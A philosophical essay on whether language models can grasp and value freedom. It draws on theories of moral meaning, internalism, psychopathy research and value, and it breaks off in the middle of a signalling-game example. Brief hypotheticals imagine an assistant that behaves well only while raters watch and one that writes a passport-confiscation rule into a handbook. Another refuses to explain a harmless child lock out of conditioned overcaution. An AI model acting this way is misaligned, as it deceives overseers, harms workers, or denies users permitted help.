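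A language model has more to learn from than McDowell's outsider does, because its training text contains the insiders' scolding, excuses and gossip as well as neutral descriptions of what people did. If a model applied "lewd" to unfamiliar cases just as insiders do, either McDowell was wrong about what an outsider can learn from descriptions, or the model had learned the point of the evaluation from text. Neither explanation would show that the model shared the insiders' morality, just as a historian of Victorian manners can understand Victorian morality without sharing it.

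"Freedom" seems less closely tied to approval than "cruel" is to disapproval. It sounds very odd to say "It was cruel, and I have nothing against it", but ordinary to say "He has been much freer since the divorce, and it has done him no good."

### Carter's case for a value-free definition

Carter holds that theorists can and should define freedom without evaluative words. In the interview with Costella, he separates three properties that people often confuse. A concept is value-free if its definition contains no ethically evaluative terms. It is value-neutral, relative to a set of ethical positions, if using it does not imply that any of them is superior. It is value-independent if someone could justify its definition without appealing to ethics. Carter claims that the concept of a person's overall freedom should be value-free, and he takes no stand on whether political concepts can be value-independent.

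van der Bijl (2019), in *Ethical detachment in defining freedom*, examines Carter's main example, a definition by the political philosopher Hillel Steiner. On this definition a person is unfree to do something if and only if another person's action would make it impossible for her to do it. Nothing in the definition praises or blames anyone. Carter compares an ethical theory to a dome, with very general ideas such as goodness at the top and the lowest stones resting on observable facts. He thinks freedom can be one of the lowest stones, defined by facts but used to evaluate.

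Carter's main argument is that a moralised definition of freedom cannot be used to justify a theory of justice. A libertarian who defends private property on the ground that it makes people freer argues in a circle if he has defined unfreedom as the violation of property rights. Carter thinks that Robert Nozick on the right and Ronald Dworkin on the left both moralise freedom, so neither can appeal to its value to show what is wrong with the other's theory of justice. Moralised definitions can also have strange implications. If only a wrongful constraint makes someone unfree, then a man whose friend has accidentally locked him in a basement is not unfree to leave.

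Dworkin denied that anyone could explain a political concept without relying on ethical commitments, and he defined liberty by what people would be able to do in an ideally egalitarian society. Carter partly agrees, since he allows that a theorist may have ethical reasons for choosing one value-free definition over another. This leaves room for the contest Gallie described, which would then be about which definition deserves the name "freedom". Carter makes a good case that political theory needs a value-free concept of freedom, but it doesn't follow that most speakers use the word that way. If they do, a system could understand freedom by working out who could prevent whom from doing what, without understanding why anyone minds being prevented.

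### Causal regulation and Moral Twin Earth

People talked about water for thousands of years before they knew any chemistry. On a causal theory of reference, their word still referred to H2O, because H2O was what they drank, washed in and gradually learned about. *How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd, 1988) starts from the view that scientific theories describe real phenomena and that ordinary scientific methods are a reliable way to learn about them, and extends this view to ethics. On Boyd's theory, "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of the word, roughly the property that shapes their beliefs about goodness and tends to correct them over time. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) attributes similar views to David Brink and Peter Railton.

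Causal regulation would require an AI system's use of "free" to depend, however indirectly, on the property the word refers to. The system would not have to define the property or care about it. The conditions in which slaves lived, for example, might influence a model's training text through memoirs, statutes and court records. The model's output would then depend on those conditions, and its use of "free" would reflect any corrections people had already made to their own use of the word.

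Suppose a model produces the sentence "The kindly treated slave is not free." On this theory, the sentence is true if the slave lacks the property that regulates the word "free". But beatings and legal ownership nearly always occurred together, and both led people to call slaves unfree. The sentence is true if the master's unchecked power regulates the word, and false if actual interference does. If neither does so alone, there may be no fact about which property the word picks out, and the sentence may be neither true nor false.

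Horgan and Timmons attacked the theory with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants call it "water", and most people judge that their word refers to this other liquid. A Twin Earther who says "Water is not H2O" therefore does not contradict anyone on Earth. Causal regulation implies the same conclusion, because different substances regulate the use of the two words.

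On Moral Twin Earth, people use the word "good" as we do, to praise, to advise and to decide what to do, but a different property regulates their use of it. In Muñoz's version, in *Moral Language and Moral Discovery*, pleasure regulates the word on Earth and beauty regulates it on Moral Twin Earth. Muñoz says that only pleasure is good, and his twin denies it. If causal regulation determines what "good" refers to, they are talking about different properties, so both may be right, and they have no more to argue about than the two speakers who said "water". But they seem to disagree about what is good. Horgan and Timmons conclude that causal regulation does not determine what "good" refers to. In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen explains that, according to this objection, causal theories may work for proper names and natural kinds but still fail for moral terms.

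The objection is less clear-cut for "free". Suppose actual interference regulates the word on Earth and unchecked power regulates it on the twin planet. An Earthling calls the kind master's slave free, and her twin calls him unfree. Someone who accepts Carter's approach could say that they are using two value-free definitions, and that they will agree about the slave's condition once they use a different word for each. But they would still disagree if each thought that calling him unfree also settled what he was owed. The objection is therefore stronger the more evaluative the word is.

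In reply, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's *Good on Twin Earth* keeps the idea of regulation but changes what regulates the use of moral terms. He points out that people revise their views of what is good or just when their moral theory changes, and do not think they should leave the matter to scientists. He suggests that moral terms refer to normatively significant kinds, the kinds that matter for how to act, rather than kinds that matter for causal explanation. If the same normatively significant kind regulates the use of "good" on both planets, the twins can disagree about it. The drawback is that nobody can find out what the word refers to without doing moral theory. An investigator who traced every causal influence on a model's use of "free" would still need a view about which of them mattered morally.

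Janice Dowell challenges the evidence instead. She argues that speaking English gives people some authority about what English words mean, but none about what words mean on an imaginary planet. This weakens the thought experiment, but a language model may provide a real case that is harder to dismiss. Raters' approval may regulate a model's use of "free" more closely than any facts about slaves do. If so, a person who argues with the model about the slave is in the Earthling's position, except that both are using English.

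### Conceptual role

Conceptual-role theorists explain the apparent disagreement on Moral Twin Earth by how people use "good". Speakers on both planets infer from "this is good" that "there is a reason to choose it", and this shared role may be enough to give the word a shared meaning. Bernard Williams, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits with the label "thick concept", described such concepts as both world-guided and action-guiding. The role of "free" would likewise include the facts that support calling someone free, the conclusions people draw from calling someone free, and the decisions these affect.

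An AI system would therefore have to make the right inferences, including that if a plan would reduce someone's freedom, that is a reason against it. It would not need to have met a slave. If a model produces the sentence about the kindly treated slave, it should also accept that the master could legally sell him tomorrow, and that a change in the law could free him even if his daily life stayed the same.

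A model that understands the word "freedom" should also avoid some inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if freedom were the ability to do what one actually wants, a perfectly contented slave would be free, and a discontented one could become freer by wanting less. Defenders of negative liberty avoid this result by defining freedom as the absence of obstacles to whatever a person *might* want to do, but some theorists of positive liberty accept it. A model that infers "he is free" from "he is contented" may therefore have misunderstood the word, or it may be using a Stoic conception of freedom.

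The example raises a difficulty for the whole theory, which has to distinguish the inferences that belong to a word's meaning from those that are merely opinions about its subject. If all of them belong to the meaning, Berlin and Pettit mean different things by "freedom" and have never disagreed about it. If only MacCallum's formula belongs to it, any system that can fill in the formula has the concept. The second option seems closer to ordinary practice, because we assume that people who argue about the slave mean the same thing by "freedom", but it makes the test easy to pass.

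### Deference to a community

Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet their word "elm" refers to elms because they rely on others who can. The example of Lucy and Peano applies the same idea to names. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) sets out a version for moral terms, in which "right" and "wrong" refer to the properties that people originally gave those names, as long as the words have been passed on without a break and each speaker intended to refer to the same thing as the previous one.

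On this account, an AI system needs only a place in the chain and perhaps the slight intention that Mandelkern and Linzen describe. The model's sentence about the slave would then be about freedom even if the model could draw no inference from it, just as Lucy's sentence was about Peano. The sentence would be true if the slave lacked whatever property the community's word refers to.

It is unclear, however, whom to defer to about "freedom". Speakers can defer to botanists about "elm", but as Sayre-McCord notes, people do not think they should defer to scientists about justice. They do not simply defer to dictionaries either. Carter's father, who taught linguistics, delighted in an East German dictionary that defined *Freiheit* as "the recognition of necessity". A citizen who accepted that definition might have called himself free even though he could not cross the border, so long as he recognised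 that he had to stay. If a model's training text came mainly from such sources, deference would connect its word "freedom" to that community's usage. Gallie's exemplar offers some help, because rival communities may all trace "freedom" back to the freeing of slaves, much as speakers trace "water" back to samples of the liquid. But the communities disagree about what the freed slaves gained, and tracing the word back through earlier speakers cannot settle that disagreement.

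### Expressivism

The three theories so far treat "the slave is not free" as a description of the slave. Expressivists, who belong to the non-cognitivist tradition, think the main function of evaluative words is to express and encourage attitudes such as approval, which are not true or false in the way beliefs are. Allan Gibbard thinks that judging an act wrong is, roughly, accepting norms against it. Blackburn holds that people project their attitudes onto the world and then talk as if they had found moral properties there, and he defends this way of talking. Expressivists can explain Moral Twin Earth easily, because two people with opposed attitudes about what to pursue disagree even if different things caused those attitudes.

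To make an evaluative judgement, an AI system would therefore need a state that works as an attitude, such as approval, a plan or the acceptance of a norm, and its sentence would have to express that state. Whether the sentence about the slave is evaluative depends on the dispute over thick terms. If "free" is a loaded word with a descriptive meaning, the model could produce a true sentence about the slave without any attitude to slavery, and expressivism would become relevant only if the model added that his condition was unjust. If evaluation is part of the meaning of "free", the sentence also expresses opposition to his condition. A model without that attitude would then resemble a machine that prints sympathy cards, which conventionally express sympathy even though the machine feels none.

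Peter Geach raised a well-known problem for this kind of theory. A lawyer may say, "If this man is not free, the court must hear his petition," without taking any view of whether he is free. But "not free" must mean the same thing in her conditional as in the assertion "This man is not free," or nobody could infer from the two that the court must hear his petition. Expressivists have developed elaborate accounts of how attitudes could support such reasoning. A language model might handle the lawyer's argument perfectly without having any attitudes, which suggests that understanding the word consists at least partly in being able to draw inferences with it. Handling the argument would not mean that the model had judged the man unfree.

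### The claim that models already grasp liberty

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* that a language model understands values before anyone trains it to behave well. They begin with a general theory of meaning as a relation between experiences. One experience, the sign, picks out another, its object, because of some surrounding arrangement, or "context". A loud noise signifies danger to an animal because of how the animal evolved, and a name signifies a person because of linguistic convention. A concept is an internalised context, which amounts to everything a thing signifies and everything that signifies it. The concept of fairness, for example, includes impartiality and the reward of effort.

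Pock and colleagues call values such as fairness and liberty social objects. On this view, what liberty is depends on the connections that members of a society have made with it over its history, many of which conflict. A child learns what "unfair" means from the norms around her, and when she shouts "That's unfair!" she adds her own slightly different understanding to the shared one.

They then apply this scheme to language models. The text a model receives is the sign, the next piece of text is the object, and training builds the model's concepts. They suggest that all the text people have written is at least a very good model of a society's social objects, and that a large language model approximates that text. They add that for values "we privilege language as the mode of truth". A model trained on enough representative text would therefore grasp morality "in concept", including its conflicts.

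This leads them to criticise the training that turns a model into an assistant. In their view, it removes most of the moral outlooks already in the model and leaves those of the trainers, rather than giving values to an amoral system. They imagine a model that labels "helping a friend spread fake news" as morally unproblematic. They suggest that before correcting the model, we might read its answer as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society.

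The theory suits contested concepts well, because a model trained on the whole dispute about freedom need not settle on one conception. Its premise about text is weaker. Pock and colleagues admit that the digital record leaves out cultures with strong oral traditions, and the same problem affects liberty, since masters, lawyers and legislators wrote far more of the surviving record of slavery than slaves did. It is also doubtful that the truth about freedom lies in language. A document may declare a man free while the guard at the gate still turns him back, and what the guard does is better evidence of whether the man is free.

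Pock and colleagues consider the objection that we put the meaning we find in a model's output there ourselves. They answer that the same is true of people, and that denying meaning to other humans for this reason leads to solipsism. But a critic can hold that people mean things whether or not anyone interprets them, and still doubt that models do. Pock and colleagues deliberately ask whether models have sign–object relations instead of whether they have mental states. Someone who thinks, like Hattiangadi or Schoubye, that meaning requires intentions could agree that models have these relations but deny that this is enough for meaning.

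### Knowing how people use a word and judging with it

A lexicographer who had read everything in English about slavery could report that Berlin's followers tend to call a kind master's slave free, while Pettit's call him unfree. She could also predict what each group would write about a new case. She would understand the community's use of "free" better than anyone in it, but she would not yet have made any judgement about the slave.

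Pock and colleagues describe language models in much the same way. They write that models are "not intentional meaning-agents", because they cannot give one context priority over others and may treat a word as having several incompatible meanings at once. They see an advantage in this, since no single coherent agent could take in everything a society means by its words. But holding incompatible meanings would be a serious defect in someone deciding whether to grant the slave's petition, because even if she is unsure, she cannot rule both that he is free and that he is not. Gallie similarly says that using a contested concept means using it against other uses, so a system that reproduces each side in proportion to its presence in the record represents the dispute without taking part in it.

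The difference between knowing how people use "free" and being able to make judgements with the word also matters when a community mostly agrees. In Victorian England, common law gave a husband control over much of his wife's property, and many people at the time would have called her a free woman. Critics said that she was not. A system that knew only how people used "free" would have to treat the critics as using the word unusually. If it could make judgements with the word, it could ask whether the critics were right, and might conclude that most people had misapplied their own concept.

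Knowledge of usage still matters, because a person who ignored how people use the word "freedom" would not be making a judgement about freedom at all. Most people do not work out their judgements from first principles, and many repeat what they have heard. But someone who makes a judgement, rather than just reporting usage, settles on some standard, rejects verdicts that conflict with it, and changes her own verdict when a relevant fact changes. None of the four theories rules this out for a machine, although expressivists would add that the verdict must express an attitude.

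The training that Pock and colleagues criticise may even bring a model closer to judging, since an assistant trained to favour one answer is less likely to argue for every side. However, an assistant could give the same verdict every time only because raters preferred it. Varying the slave's case in ways the raters never considered would help show whether the assistant is judging or only repeating their preference.

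## Arguments about whether understanding an ethical term requires caring

An assistant that passed this test, judging new versions of the slave's case by a consistent standard that no rater had taught it, might still be indifferent to the slave. Some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong and be wholly indifferent to it, so an indifferent assistant would not have made a moral judgement. Others think that judging and caring are separate, though they usually go together in people.

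### Internalism and externalism

Motivational internalism is the view that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. Internalists think this follows from what a moral judgement is, much as being unmarried follows from what a bachelor is. The motivation can be weak. A landlord who judges that he ought to give notice before entering a flat, but enters without giving it, is not a counterexample as long as the judgement made him a little reluctant.

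Motivational externalists deny that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected. They agree that moral judgements usually move people, but most of them think the motivation comes from a separate desire, such as sympathy or a wish to be decent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), the externalist David Brink holds that such desires may be so deeply rooted in human nature that moral motivation is widespread and predictable, though not guaranteed.

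Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2012), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, warn against confusing internalism with the view that a moral obligation always gives a person a reason to act. Internalism is about the moral judgements people make. A tyrant who sees nothing wrong with holding political prisoners may have an obligation to release them, but internalists do not expect it to motivate him.

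Internalism therefore bears on freedom only indirectly. The secret policeman who understands free speech can judge that a pamphleteer is free to publish without judging that he ought to do anything about it. If Carter is right that freedom has a value-free definition, judgements about who is free are not moral judgements, and an internalist can accept that the policeman understands them fully without caring. To show that understanding freedom requires valuing it, a philosopher would have to both defend internalism and show that evaluation is part of what "freedom" means.

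### Smith's defence of internalism

Michael Smith defended internalism in 1994 by asking what happens when people change their moral judgements. In the encyclopedia's example, Jones thinks abortion is wrong and protests outside a clinic, until Thomson persuades her that it is permissible. Unless Jones is depressed or weak-willed, we expect her to stop protesting. Smith thinks internalists can explain this best, because on their view the new judgement brings a new motivation.

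An externalist has to identify a desire that would change Jones's motivation whenever Jones's opinion changes. Smith argues that the only candidate is a desire to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, and that a person who cared only about that would have "a fetish or moral vice". Good people, he says, care directly about their friends, justice and equality. Externalists reply that someone can have both motives. Sigrun Svavarsdottir suggests that a desire to be moral may lead a person to help someone in need, and that her desire to help may later motivate her on its own.

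An assistant trained to comply with its written guidelines, whatever they required, would resemble Smith's fetishist. It might defend prisoners' rights under one set of guidelines and abandon them under the next. Its conduct would follow its verdicts as reliably as Jones's follows hers, but it would not value freedom. A reliable link between verdicts and conduct is therefore weak evidence about what a system cares about, if it cares about anything.

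Smith argues that if someone judges it right to do something, then either she has some motivation to do it or she is practically irrational. This allows for moral motivation to fail when people are irrational. He thinks that to judge an act right is to judge that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational, so someone who makes that judgement but lacks the desire falls short by her own standard. The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that this may be trivial. If practical rationality just means wanting to do what one judges best, Smith's thesis is true by definition, and it applies to judgements about which train to catch as much as to judgements about slavery.

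### The amoralist

Brink's main argument against internalism rests on the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgements sincerely and competently but is entirely unmoved by them, even though he is not exhausted, depressed or weak-willed. He might agree that he ought to release the people he is holding captive, but ask why he should care what he ought to do. Philosophers have long taken that question seriously, which would be odd if nobody could coherently ask it. Brink objects that internalists make the amoralist conceptually impossible, although we can apparently imagine him without contradiction.

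Internalists usually answer with an idea from R. M. Hare, who held that a person who calls things wrong without caring uses the word in an "inverted commas" sense. A criminal who wants a shorter sentence may tell the judge he knows that what he did was "wrong". He means that other people call it wrong, and he can report their opinion without being moved by it.

This reply works for the criminal, but it is less convincing for someone who used to act on her judgement. A woman might work for the sick and poor for twenty years because she thinks she ought to, then decide she has done enough and lose her motivation, while still thinking she ought to continue. She is not depressed, and it is hard to believe that the word "ought" has changed its meaning for her. Some internalists have therefore loosened the connection between moral judgement and motivation. On "deferred" internalism, a judgement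 can be moral without motivating anyone, so long as suitably related judgements do motivate, such as the woman's own earlier ones.

Ordinary speakers seem to have some sympathy with internalism. Jesse Prinz cites a study in which participants read about two people who smoke marijuana. One says smoking it is wrong, but feels no guilt and does not mind when others do it. The other says there is nothing wrong with it, but feels guilty and disapproves of other smokers. Most participants concluded that only the smoker who felt guilty really thought it was wrong. People who reason this way would probably doubt a machine's condemnation of slavery if they believed the machine felt nothing. The study is evidence about how people attribute moral beliefs, but they could be mistaken about what such beliefs require.

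### Whether a language model speaks in inverted commas

Hare's reply seems to fit language models well. A model first learns to predict text, so its statement that slavery is wrong looks like a prediction of what people would say about slavery.

But a person who uses "wrong" in inverted commas is claiming something about other people's opinions, and should withdraw the claim if those opinions change. A model may write that slavery would still be wrong in a society where everyone approved of it. If "wrong" in its output meant "what people call wrong", that sentence would contradict itself. The model may well have learned the sentence from people, but that doesn't change what "wrong" means in it. Similarly, Lucy was still talking about Peano even though she took everything she said about him from a web page.

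Hare's criminal could also use "wrong" in the ordinary way, but he chooses to pretend to make a judgement because he wants a shorter sentence. A model that had no ordinary use of the word, and no aim that pretending would serve, would not be doing the same thing. It would be closer to someone who has learned to speak correctly about right and wrong in a language whose speakers he has never met.

Jon Tresan considers a communal form of deferred internalism, on which a person's belief is moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people in her community. This view might even count the model's sentence as expressing a moral belief, since the people whose writing trained the model often act on the belief that slavery is wrong. But a defender would have to show that the model belongs to those people's community, as the tired charity worker plainly does, and is more than a record of what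 its members wrote.

It is also hard to say what being unmoved would mean for a system that only produces text. If a user asks whether an employer may keep his housekeeper's passport, the model answers "no" and does nothing else. Its judgement and conduct can differ when it has a task to carry out, as when an employer asks it to write a staff handbook that requires new housekeepers to hand in their passports. An assistant that condemned the practice in one conversation and wrote the rule without comment in another would resemble Brink's amoralist. If it objected or left the rule out, an internalist would have to say whether what connected its judgement to its conduct was a motivation.

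### Evidence from psychopathy

Externalists would have a stronger case if they could point to a real amoralist, and psychopaths are the obvious candidates. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include dishonesty, superficial charm, and a lack of empathy and guilt. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris quotes the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who compared one patient to a colour-blind man who "can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands", but has no way of realising that he does not. This description helps internalists, since a man who only repeats the words is not making moral judgements. A sceptic about language models could describe them in the same way.

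In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths understand morality, using a task that Elliot Turiel and others had developed for children. A researcher describes an act, such as hitting a classmate or talking in class, and asks whether it would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three say talking would then be acceptable but hitting would not. Psychologists call the rule against talking conventional and the rule against hitting moral.

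Blair concluded that psychopaths were significantly more likely than his comparison group to miss this distinction. As Neil Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychopaths in Blair's small sample tended to deny that any transgression was acceptable, whoever permitted it, so they treated talking in class much as other people treat hitting. Blair attributed this to a lack of empathy. Someone unaffected by other people's suffering may never learn that it is a reason not to hurt them, whatever a teacher says. In 1997 he and his colleagues found that psychopathic men had weaker skin-conductance responses, a sign of emotional arousal, to pictures of crying faces, but responded normally to threatening pictures, such as a shark's open mouth.

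Offenders may also condemn everything to look reformed. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, therefore gave 109 incarcerated offenders a forced-choice version of the task, which leaves less room for this strategy. Total psychopathy score did not predict performance, but some components of psychopathy did, as did IQ, which is not part of the disorder. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

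Someone who knew only how most people classify the acts could do well on a forced-choice test, so the result is compatible with Hare's claim that amoralists speak in inverted commas. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of American online workers designed to separate a person's own standards from their knowledge of other people's. Some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The answers suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others in both respects.

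Other tests have found only small differences. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in all. Some studies used dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a train that would kill five people. Others asked participants which reasons mattered most in a moral problem. The correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was .16 for the dilemmas and .10 for the reasoning tests. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers. These results make it hard to believe that psychopaths are blind to morality in general, though they don't directly test Blair's finding because the studies used different tasks. Larsen notes that, on one interpretation, such results falsify theories that an emotional impairment makes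 psychopaths' moral psychology abnormal throughout.

One exception is a study by Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), which found that psychopathic offenders were more likely than other offenders to judge accidental harm permissible. This suggests that they gave less weight to the victim's injury. Sackris makes a more general criticism in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, where he doubts that moral judgement is a distinct mental process. If it is not, failing Turiel's task cannot show that someone lacks a special capacity for it.

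A study of 102 students by Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, comes closest to showing moral judgement without motivation. For each of ten moral dilemmas, the students said whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Those with more psychopathic traits said more often that they would harm one person to save several, but they were no more likely to call this acceptable. However, these were students imagining what they would do, and someone who would kill one person to save five is not necessarily indifferent to morality.

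### Evidence from brain damage

Roskies thinks that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex are a clearer counterexample to internalism than psychopaths are. On standard tests these patients reason normally and make moral claims that agree with other people's, but in daily life they have difficulty following social rules. They also lack the usual skin-conductance response to emotionally charged material, which Roskies takes as evidence that their judgements do not motivate them. Many acquired the damage as adults, after years of using moral words normally, so the claim that they never learned what the words mean is less plausible for them than for psychopaths.

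Critics have questioned nearly every step of Roskies's argument. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argue that the patients are motivated when they make moral judgements, and that they may be using moral words in inverted commas. Skin conductance is an indirect measure of motivation, since a person can surely want to keep a promise without sweating. Patients who suffered the damage early in life are sometimes violent, while those who suffered it later are not, either because their moral judgements still restrain them or because they are keeping to old habits. Other critics think that the patients have trouble with practical decisions of every kind, and that this occasionally shows in moral situations. Roskies acknowledged in 2007 that nobody had yet run the best-designed tests.

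Internalists claim that moral judgment is necessarily connected to motivation, so one person who sincerely judged that she ought to act but had no motivation to do so would refute them. But internalists can reply that she was not sincere or did not understand what she was saying, and no questionnaire or skin sensor can measure sincerity independently of what a person cares about. Many philosophers therefore doubt that experiments could settle this kind of conceptual dispute.

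Most people who give good moral answers can reasonably be expected to act on them, but psychopaths and patients with ventromedial damage often don't. These cases are most useful as a warning against inferring that a model will protect anyone's freedom because it answers questions about freedom well. That inference applies an assumption about people to a system that did not grow up as they do. The cases are less useful for showing that a model could make moral judgements without wanting anything. Psychopaths want money and admiration, among other things, and the brain-damaged patients spent years acting on their judgements before they were injured, so neither group shows that a system that has never had a desire can make moral judgements.

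### Hills on moral understanding

A person can know that an act is wrong without understanding why. Suppose a trustworthy friend tells a visitor from abroad that it is wrong for an employer to keep his housekeeper's passport, and the visitor believes her. The visitor now knows that it is wrong. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that to understand why it is wrong, she must also be able to work with the reasons. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons and find the reasons given the conclusion. She can also do this for similar cases that nobody has explained to her.

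If the visitor understood that the housekeeper needs the passport to leave, she would see a similar wrong if an employer withheld three months' wages until the housekeeper's contract ended. She would see nothing wrong if he kept the passport in a safe because the housekeeper asked him to and returned it whenever she wanted it. Her friend could tell her that the passport matters because it lets the housekeeper leave, and she could remember this and still not see what is wrong with withholding the wages. On Hills's account, she would then know why withholding the passport is wrong but not understand why.

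Hills thinks these abilities matter because they let a person act for the right reasons. Someone who returns a housekeeper's passport only because a friend told her to, and not because the housekeeper can't leave without it, does the right thing but not for the right reason.

None of the abilities is a motive, so the secret policeman could have all of them. An assistant could in principle have them too, but only if it has beliefs, because Hills holds that a person who understands why something is wrong also believes that it is wrong. Fluent explanation is only partial evidence that an assistant has these abilities, because it could reach a verdict in one way and then compose an unrelated explanation, as people do when they defend a decision they made out of dislike.

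Other philosophers think Hills asks too little. Laura Frances Callahan has argued that full moral understanding also involves a person's feelings and motivation. One reason to agree is that people have to notice a moral problem before they can reason about it. A guest who feels uneasy when the housekeeper glances at the locked drawer may ask a question that a cleverer guest would never think of. A user who asks a model whether the employer is acting wrongly has already noticed the problem, so a good answer reveals little about whether the model would have noticed it unprompted.

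### What it takes to hold a value

On the simplest account, to value something is to desire it, so to value freedom is to want people to be free. Many philosophers define a desire by its "direction of fit". A belief ought to change when it does not match the world, whereas a desire disposes its owner to change the world to match the desire. This definition does not mention feeling, so a system without consciousness could have desires in this sense. But people also want things they do not value. A smoker may badly want a cigarette and still be glad to lose the craving. David Lewis therefore proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. A system would then need desires about its own desires, but it would still not need to feel anything.

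Another account is that valuing freedom is believing that freedom is valuable. This account correctly implies that the driver does not value smoking, since he does not believe that smoking is good. But a man can sincerely believe that monastic life is valuable, never think about it, and do nothing when the local monastery closes, and we would not normally say that he values it. This is probably the easiest account for a language model to satisfy, because it requires only the belief. It requires consciousness only if belief does, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

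Samuel Scheffler holds that valuing something involves believing that it is valuable, treating considerations about it as reasons for action when they are relevant, and being liable to various emotions about it that one regards as appropriate. Someone who values freedom is angry when the police arrest a newspaper editor, thinks the arrest deserves her anger, and is relieved when they let him go. A man who believes that monasteries are valuable but never thinks about them meets little of this description beyond having the belief.

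Of these accounts, only Scheffler's explicitly requires emotion. Whether it also requires consciousness depends on what an emotion is. If emotions such as anger must be felt, a system that feels nothing cannot value anything in Scheffler's sense. A functionalist might instead define anger as a state that fixes attention on an offence, makes a response more urgent and fades when the offender makes amends. A machine could have that state without feeling it, though many people would deny that the state was anger.

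A purely dispositional account keeps only the part about reasons. It requires a person's judgements, choices and responses to stably reflect those reasons, but it does not require feeling or consciousness. Critics can object that this is too permissive. It might seem to count a government minister as valuing freedom if he defends the free press for thirty years because a foreign patron pays him to. A defender can answer that the minister does not meet the requirement, since his reason is the money and he would stop if the payments did. An assistant that protected people's freedom only when it expected approval would also fail to meet it, even if its conduct looked perfect while raters were watching.

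A harder objection to answer is that a disposition can be complete and still leave out caring. For example, a woman might visit her brother in prison every week, pay for his lawyer and write to her member of parliament, yet feel nothing on the day of his release. Some people would say that she does her duty by him but does not really care whether he is free. On the dispositional account, she values his freedom unless feelings are among the required responses. That may be enough for her brother, who needs a lawyer more than he needs her joy. Likewise, someone deciding whether to let an AI system handle parole applications has reason to care mainly about its dispositions. But the dispositional account is not enough to establish whether the system cares about prisoners.

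### Whether trained values are the system's own

Even if a model met the conditions of one of these accounts, a critic could object that its values belong to the developers who trained it. But children also get values from parents and schools, and we do not usually say that an adult's love of liberty belongs to the people who taught it to her.

Pock and colleagues present a version of the objection in a poster, using Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962). The authorities force Alex, a violent young man, to watch films of violence while a drug makes him feel sick. Afterwards he feels ill whenever he sees anything immoral. Pock and colleagues ask whether this treatment, the Ludovico method, has made him moral, and whether training a language model directly on moral content is similar.

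Alex has not learned to value other people's safety. He does not want them to be safe, believe that their safety matters or feel anything for them. He has a stable disposition to avoid violence, but only because violence makes him nauseous. In the novel he cannot fight even to defend himself. He also becomes ill when he hears Beethoven, because the doctors played classical music with the films. His aversion extends to whatever accompanied the drug, whether or not there is anything wrong with it.

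Other people caused the change, but that does not explain what is wrong with it. A toddler who lets go of her brother's hair because her father frowns is not responding to her brother's pain either, and philosophers since Aristotle have thought that moral education starts with habits of this kind. Later she learns why hurting people is wrong and applies the lesson to cases her father never mentioned, which may include his own behavior, such as reading her diary. On Christman's view, it also matters whether she would reject the value if she reflected on how she acquired it. Most people who learned kindness from a frowning father would not reject it for that reason, whereas Alex has good reason to reject what the doctors did to him.

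Training a model on raters' preferences resembles conditioning in that it adjusts the model's parameters whether or not the model has any reason to accept the change. But Alex in *A Clockwork Orange* still wants to be violent after his treatment, and it is not clear that a model has a suppressed desire of that kind. Pock and colleagues think such training removes moral outlooks from a model, but those outlooks were hardly the model's values if it could not give any of them priority.

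What a model learned in training matters more than the fact that it was trained. Suppose an assistant refuses to help a man lock his wife in their house. If it refuses only because the request resembles ones that raters penalized it for helping with, it may still help him with a plan to take her car keys, phone and bank card "for safekeeping". It may also refuse to tell a parent how to fit a child lock, much as Alex in *A Clockwork Orange*, after being conditioned against violence, can't bear to hear Beethoven. If it objects to the plan and explains the child lock, it has learned something closer to a reason, even though it learned this from raters' scores.

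The child still differs from the model in that nobody has to teach her to dislike being shut in a room. When adults tell her that freedom matters, she can compare what they say with that experience, and she may conclude that they allow her too little freedom. Training on text gives a model many descriptions of confinement but no such experience. It can compare one text with another, and might find that its developers' guidelines contradict themselves. But if the texts and the guidelines were wrong about freedom in the same way, the model would have less evidence of the error than the child has.

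## Formal models and agents that learn without human language

An artificial agent that learned by acting in an environment, and never read human text, could not have borrowed its concepts from human authors. It might learn about confinement more the way a child does. Researchers have trained such agents to invent signals and play games, and others have defined a quantity resembling freedom that an agent of this kind could calculate for itself.

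### How a signal gains a meaning

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how words could have conventional meanings even though people could not have used words to agree on the first ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a convention is a regularity that could have been otherwise, such as driving on the right. Lewis described a game in which a sender sees the state of the world but can only signal, while a receiver sees only the signal but can act.

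Suppose a sender in a watchtower can see whether a gate is open or locked, and the two states are equally likely. She can raise a red flag or a blue one. The receiver, who cannot see the gate, can walk to it or stay where he is. Each gets one point if he walks when the gate is open or stays when it is locked, and otherwise neither gets a point.

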